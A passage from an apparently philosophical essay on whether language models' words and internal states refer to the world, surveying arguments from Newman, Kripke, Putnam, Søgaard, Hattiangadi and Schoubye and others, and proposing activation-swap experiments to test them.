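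Language and vision models may have similar internal structure because their data reflects the same world, or because people selected that data in similar ways. The models learn from different files, but what people choose to write about probably overlaps with what they choose to photograph. A similarity score also needs a baseline, as a probe's score does.

A better test would use facts that text and photographs present differently. Most sheep are white, so people have more reason to mention a sheep's colour when it is black. If a language model's state for the colour of a typical sheep matched a vision model's rather than the most common phrase, shared writing habits would be a poor explanation for the match.

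Even perfect agreement would only relate one network's representations to another's. Søgaard accepts this. He distinguishes weak reference, which connects a model with some other representation of the world, from strong reference, which connects it with the world itself, and he claims to have evidence only for weak reference.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. His objection also applies to any theory on which structure alone determines what a state is about.

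Suppose a model has three internal points, p, q and r, and there are three towns, A, B and C:

| Internal points | Distance | Towns | Distance in km |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 3 | A and B | 3 |
| q and r | 4 | B and C | 4 |
| p and r | 5 | A and C | 5 |

There are six ways to pair the points with the towns, but only one preserves all the distances. For example, if p stood for B and q for A, the distance of 4 between q and r would have to match the 5 km between A and C. So once we know that the points stand for these three towns, the distances determine which point stands for which town.

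But the distances alone don't pick out these towns, because any other three towns 3, 4 and 5 km apart fit equally well. Adding more points helps, because another part of the world is very unlikely to have thousands of towns with exactly the same distances between them. Newman's objection, however, doesn't depend on finding another set of towns. We could define a relation that holds to degree 3 between a spoon and a song, 4 between the song and a Tuesday, and 5 between the spoon and the Tuesday, and the model's points would match those too. If any relation is allowed, we can infer almost nothing from matching structures except how many things the world contains.

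Søgaard replies that the relation inside a language model is fixed, because researchers measure similarity between activations by the angle between them. He adds that the relations outside the model must be interpretable, such as distance in time or space. The first reply restricts only the model's side of the match. The second excludes the spoon and the song, but it relies on people to say which relations are interpretable, and the grounding problem was to explain reference without an interpreter.

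Williams's requirement of exploitation works better here, because an invented relation among a spoon, a song and a Tuesday doesn't help explain why a model answers questions about towns correctly. Søgaard cites a similar condition from Nicholas Shea, that the correspondence itself must explain how well the system performs, along with studies in which models with a closer match perform better. But better training could improve both the match and the performance. Frances Egan also objects that Shea's condition appeals to the simplicity of an explanation, and argues that what is simple for us to explain shouldn't determine what a state is about.

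Similarity, like mutual information, is symmetric, so it can't determine which of two things represents the other. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, considers theories in which norms of use determine this. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a lost tourist uses it in Brussels. Ruyant argues that, by this standard, language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers had in mind, and don't represent the world directly. This account is plausible for a whole model as a product, but makers have no norms for using an internal state that tracks latitude if they don't know it exists.

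### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Saul Kripke argued that names refer through chains of speakers. Parents name a child, their friends learn the name from them, other people learn it from the friends, and centuries later a student learns it from a book. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, who had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel, but his message is still about Peano because his use of the name goes back to Peano.

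Hilary Putnam pointed out that speakers also depend on experts, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong. If his own abilities alone determined what his word meant, it would mean "elm or beech" and he would be right. His word refers to beeches because other people can tell the difference and he uses the word as they do.

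Mandelkern and Linzen then replace Luke with a language model that trains on the same sentence and later produces it. They argue that the strings the model trains on have a history that connects "Peano" to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. This is their reply to the sceptic's objection that the model has only ever received strings of symbols. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, those letters would have no such connection. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of this, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

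A name's reference can change as speakers pass it on. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. He proposed that each name belongs to a practice with two kinds of participants. Producers deal with the named thing directly and keep the information about it up to date. Consumers only draw on that information, as everyone alive does with "Aristotle". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models are consumers of names and never producers. This seems a fair description of a model trained on text, and it keeps part of the sceptic's view, because the practice would collapse if everyone were a consumer.

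According to this version, the model has internally stored the information that goes with a name. Researchers could look for separate states for two people called John Smith, then swap them and see whether the facts in the model's answer change together, which would support the claim. It would count against the claim if the model chose the name from the previous word or two, as simple statistical models do.

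Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to libraries and copying machines. A copy has derivative meaning, which it gets from the basic meaning of the author's original words. A program that picks single words at random, according to how common they are, can produce words that refer in this way, but its strings of words have no meaning as a whole. On their view, a language model can produce meaningful strings because how it assembles words is sensitive to whether the result is intelligible. The comparison is hardest to apply when a model gives a new name to a new thing, such as a molecule it has just designed, because no earlier author supplied the reference.

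Cappelen and Dever hold that a system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's information under that name came from a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer whenever it told another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this objection if the model groups its information by person instead of by spelling, which the experiment with two John Smiths would test.

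Søgaard objects that theories of this kind are too permissive. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. This is a serious problem for a theory of understanding, but less serious for Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether the words refer. Their example is a student who refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

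### Whether internal states inherit reference

Speakers pass on words. Nobody passed Llama-2 an internal state that tracks latitude, and no community used one before. So even if the chain of speakers shows that a model's word "Oslo" refers to Oslo, it doesn't directly show that any of the model's activations do.

One way to extend the account is to say that an activation is about Oslo when the model computes it from a use of the name that refers to Oslo. On this view, if the model reads "Paris, Texas" and its latitude state takes the value for northern France, that value is wrong because the writer meant the town in Texas. But the chain explains only which place the state is about. Structure, selection or the way the model uses the value has to determine whether it represents latitude or climate. A combination like Søgaard's therefore looks more promising for internal states than inherited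 reference alone.

Even for words, history alone may not determine reference. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Oxygen was present whenever people used the word for the liquid in front of them, so the word's history leads back to both. He considers the answer that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but chemists use "water" for substances of different purity depending on what they are doing. The most natural reply is that people talk about drinking water and sailing on it, but say different things about oxygen. A language model can pick up this difference, but the reply relies on patterns of use as well as the word's history.

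### Whether deferring takes an intention

Kripke thought that each new speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark learned it through a chain of speakers leading back to the emperor, but now uses it for the aardvark. Ostertag concludes that Kripke's account doesn't easily show that language models refer to things, because they would need such intentions.

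Mandelkern and Linzen say that if an intention is necessary, it must be very slight, because few speakers could state it. It might be only an intention to take part in a community's language, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have one. Grindrod, drawing on the philosopher Emma Borg, answers instead that speakers' intentions may explain how a convention began, but people can later follow it without having the same intentions. The aardvark example supports this answer as well as it supports Kripke's, because it shows that a new intention can break a chain, not that a chain needs an intention to maintain it.

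Researchers could test for a functional counterpart of this difference. They could give a model one story about the emperor and another about a household with an aardvark called Napoleon, then swap the activations at the name between the two stories. If the model began describing an animal's diet in the story about the emperor, it would have separate states for continuing the old use of the name and adopting a new one. Whether to call those states intentions would still be a philosophical question.

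### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the most developed case for denying meaning to everything a language model writes. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat, but what she says is false because she means the animal. Neither the word nor the situation overrides her intention.

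They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and countless possible languages would give them different meanings, so something has to connect a speaker with one particular language. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on which variety of English they are speaking.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise denies that models have even implicit beliefs and intentions about words, which makes it harder to resist than a denial of conscious plans alone. They count a concept that corresponds to a word as an implicit belief about it, and a connection from such a concept to behaviour as an implicit intention. They argue that the program for splitting text into tokens ignores units of meaning, and gives "bat" the same number whether it names an animal or a piece of sports equipment.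 The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so it has no information that its numbers stand for words. And its training rewards only the prediction of tokens.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats" hasn't said anything about bats. Readers supply what the pair call ersatz meaning by treating the sentence as if a competent speaker had written it. Readers can still learn from the sentence, because its most sensible interpretation is often true.

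The argument about "bat" holds only for the first step of a model's computation. Grindrod explains that older systems gave a word one vector for all its uses, whereas transformers recompute the vector from the surrounding text. So a later layer can distinguish the animal from the cricket bat. If researchers replaced the state for the animal with the state for the cricket bat, and the model then wrote about cricket instead of caves, it would have something very like the connection from concept to behaviour that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. If researchers couldn't find separate states that control the text, that would support Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise.

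Sceptics would be assuming their own conclusion if they replied that such states are only sensitive to patterns of tokens and aren't concepts of anything. Their observation that a transformer can also process proteins is weaker evidence than it seems. Nothing in the signals reaching neurons in the visual cortex identifies them as having begun as light, yet few people conclude that visual states are about nothing.

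Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another, better argument. If a community's language had the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and its texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. So the model isn't sensitive to what the words mean.

This argument works against the view that a model's weights determine what its words refer to. Someone who explains reference by chains of speakers can accept it, because Putnam described the same situation for people. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there had the same beliefs and habits as people here, yet their word "water" referred to a different liquid. Nobody infers from this that our word is meaningless. Two models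 with the same weights but different training texts could likewise refer to different things.

### Meaning without reference

On the inferential view, a model can mean something by its words because it has learned how they relate to one another, even if none of them refers to anything in the world. Søgaard quotes Piantadosi and Hill's observation that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent. The view fits logical words best. Someone who infers "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" and "B" together, seems to know all there is to know about "and".

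Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But nothing makes its voltages statements that could be true or false. Their argument can be extended, because the same gate computes "or" if an engineer decides that a high voltage stands for "false" and a low one for "true". Its output is then false only when both inputs are false. So the pattern of inputs and outputs doesn't determine which logical word the gate expresses, just as three distances don't determine which towns they are about.

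Someone who holds that models have only inferential meaning can accept that this meaning doesn't connect words to things in the world. It is harder to say what evidence could show that a model has more than inferential meaning. If researchers edit one fact in a model and its related answers change consistently, that supports inferential meaning, but reference might produce the same result. Better evidence would come from cases where facts and text diverge, as with Sydney and Canberra. According to Søgaard, even Baggio and Murphy seem to accept that chains of speakers fix the reference of some kinds of words, so the dispute is partly about how far that explanation extends.

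Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already connected with the world. They call an answer sound if

what the answer claims ⊆ what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable content

An answer that the accepted sources don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. An answer that repeats an error in those sources is sound but false. This standard is useful for checking answers, and it doesn't require the model to refer to anything. But a student who has only read about Peano also relies on other people's connection with him, and the student still refers to Peano when using his name. The reliance on sources that lets this standard avoid the question of reference may also be what lets the model's words refer.

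### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, from June 2026, proposes that both sides oversimplify reference. A single link from "Paris" to Paris doesn't explain how speakers distinguish the French capital from the town in Texas, accept corrections, or recognize the city under another description. The paper calls this set of abilities a referential profile. People form profiles through perception, memory and feeling as well as language. A model can inherit only parts of them from text, so the paper describes the model's reference as derivative and specific to machines.

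Next-token training helps to form profiles because it compares every possible continuation. If p is the probability that a model gives to a token, one step of training changes the token's score in proportion to

- 1 − p, if it is the token that came next
- −p, if it is any other token

Suppose a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.3. Training then raises the score for "France" in proportion to 0.4 and lowers the score for "Texas" in proportion to 0.3. Over many passages, the model learns to use context to tell which Paris is meant and which facts about it matter.

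*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* takes three kinds of evidence from inside models as strong reason to say that models have reference of their own kind. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even though it receives the name as several tokens. In BERT, Damai Dai and colleagues identified neurons that contribute to particular facts, such as the capital of a country, and explored editing those neurons to change the facts. Other researchers found directions for emotions that change the tone of a model's writing.

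The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models have stable internal states for particular things and facts, and that these states affect what they write. If amplifying a feature makes a model keep mentioning a bridge, that doesn't show that the feature is about the bridge rather than the phrase and the words that usually appear with it. Profiles also don't replace the other accounts, because the paper traces the profiles' connection with the world to human practice, as theories of inherited reference do. The paper adds a description of how a model might use what it inherits.

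The proposal would gain support if changing one state changed a whole profile together. Replacing the state for Paris, France, with the state for Paris, Texas, should change the model's answers about the river, the climate and the local government, and the model should accept corrections that fit the Texas town. The swap should also work for descriptions such as "the city where the Louvre is". If it changed only sentences containing the word "Paris", the state would be tied to the word, and the idea of a profile would add little.
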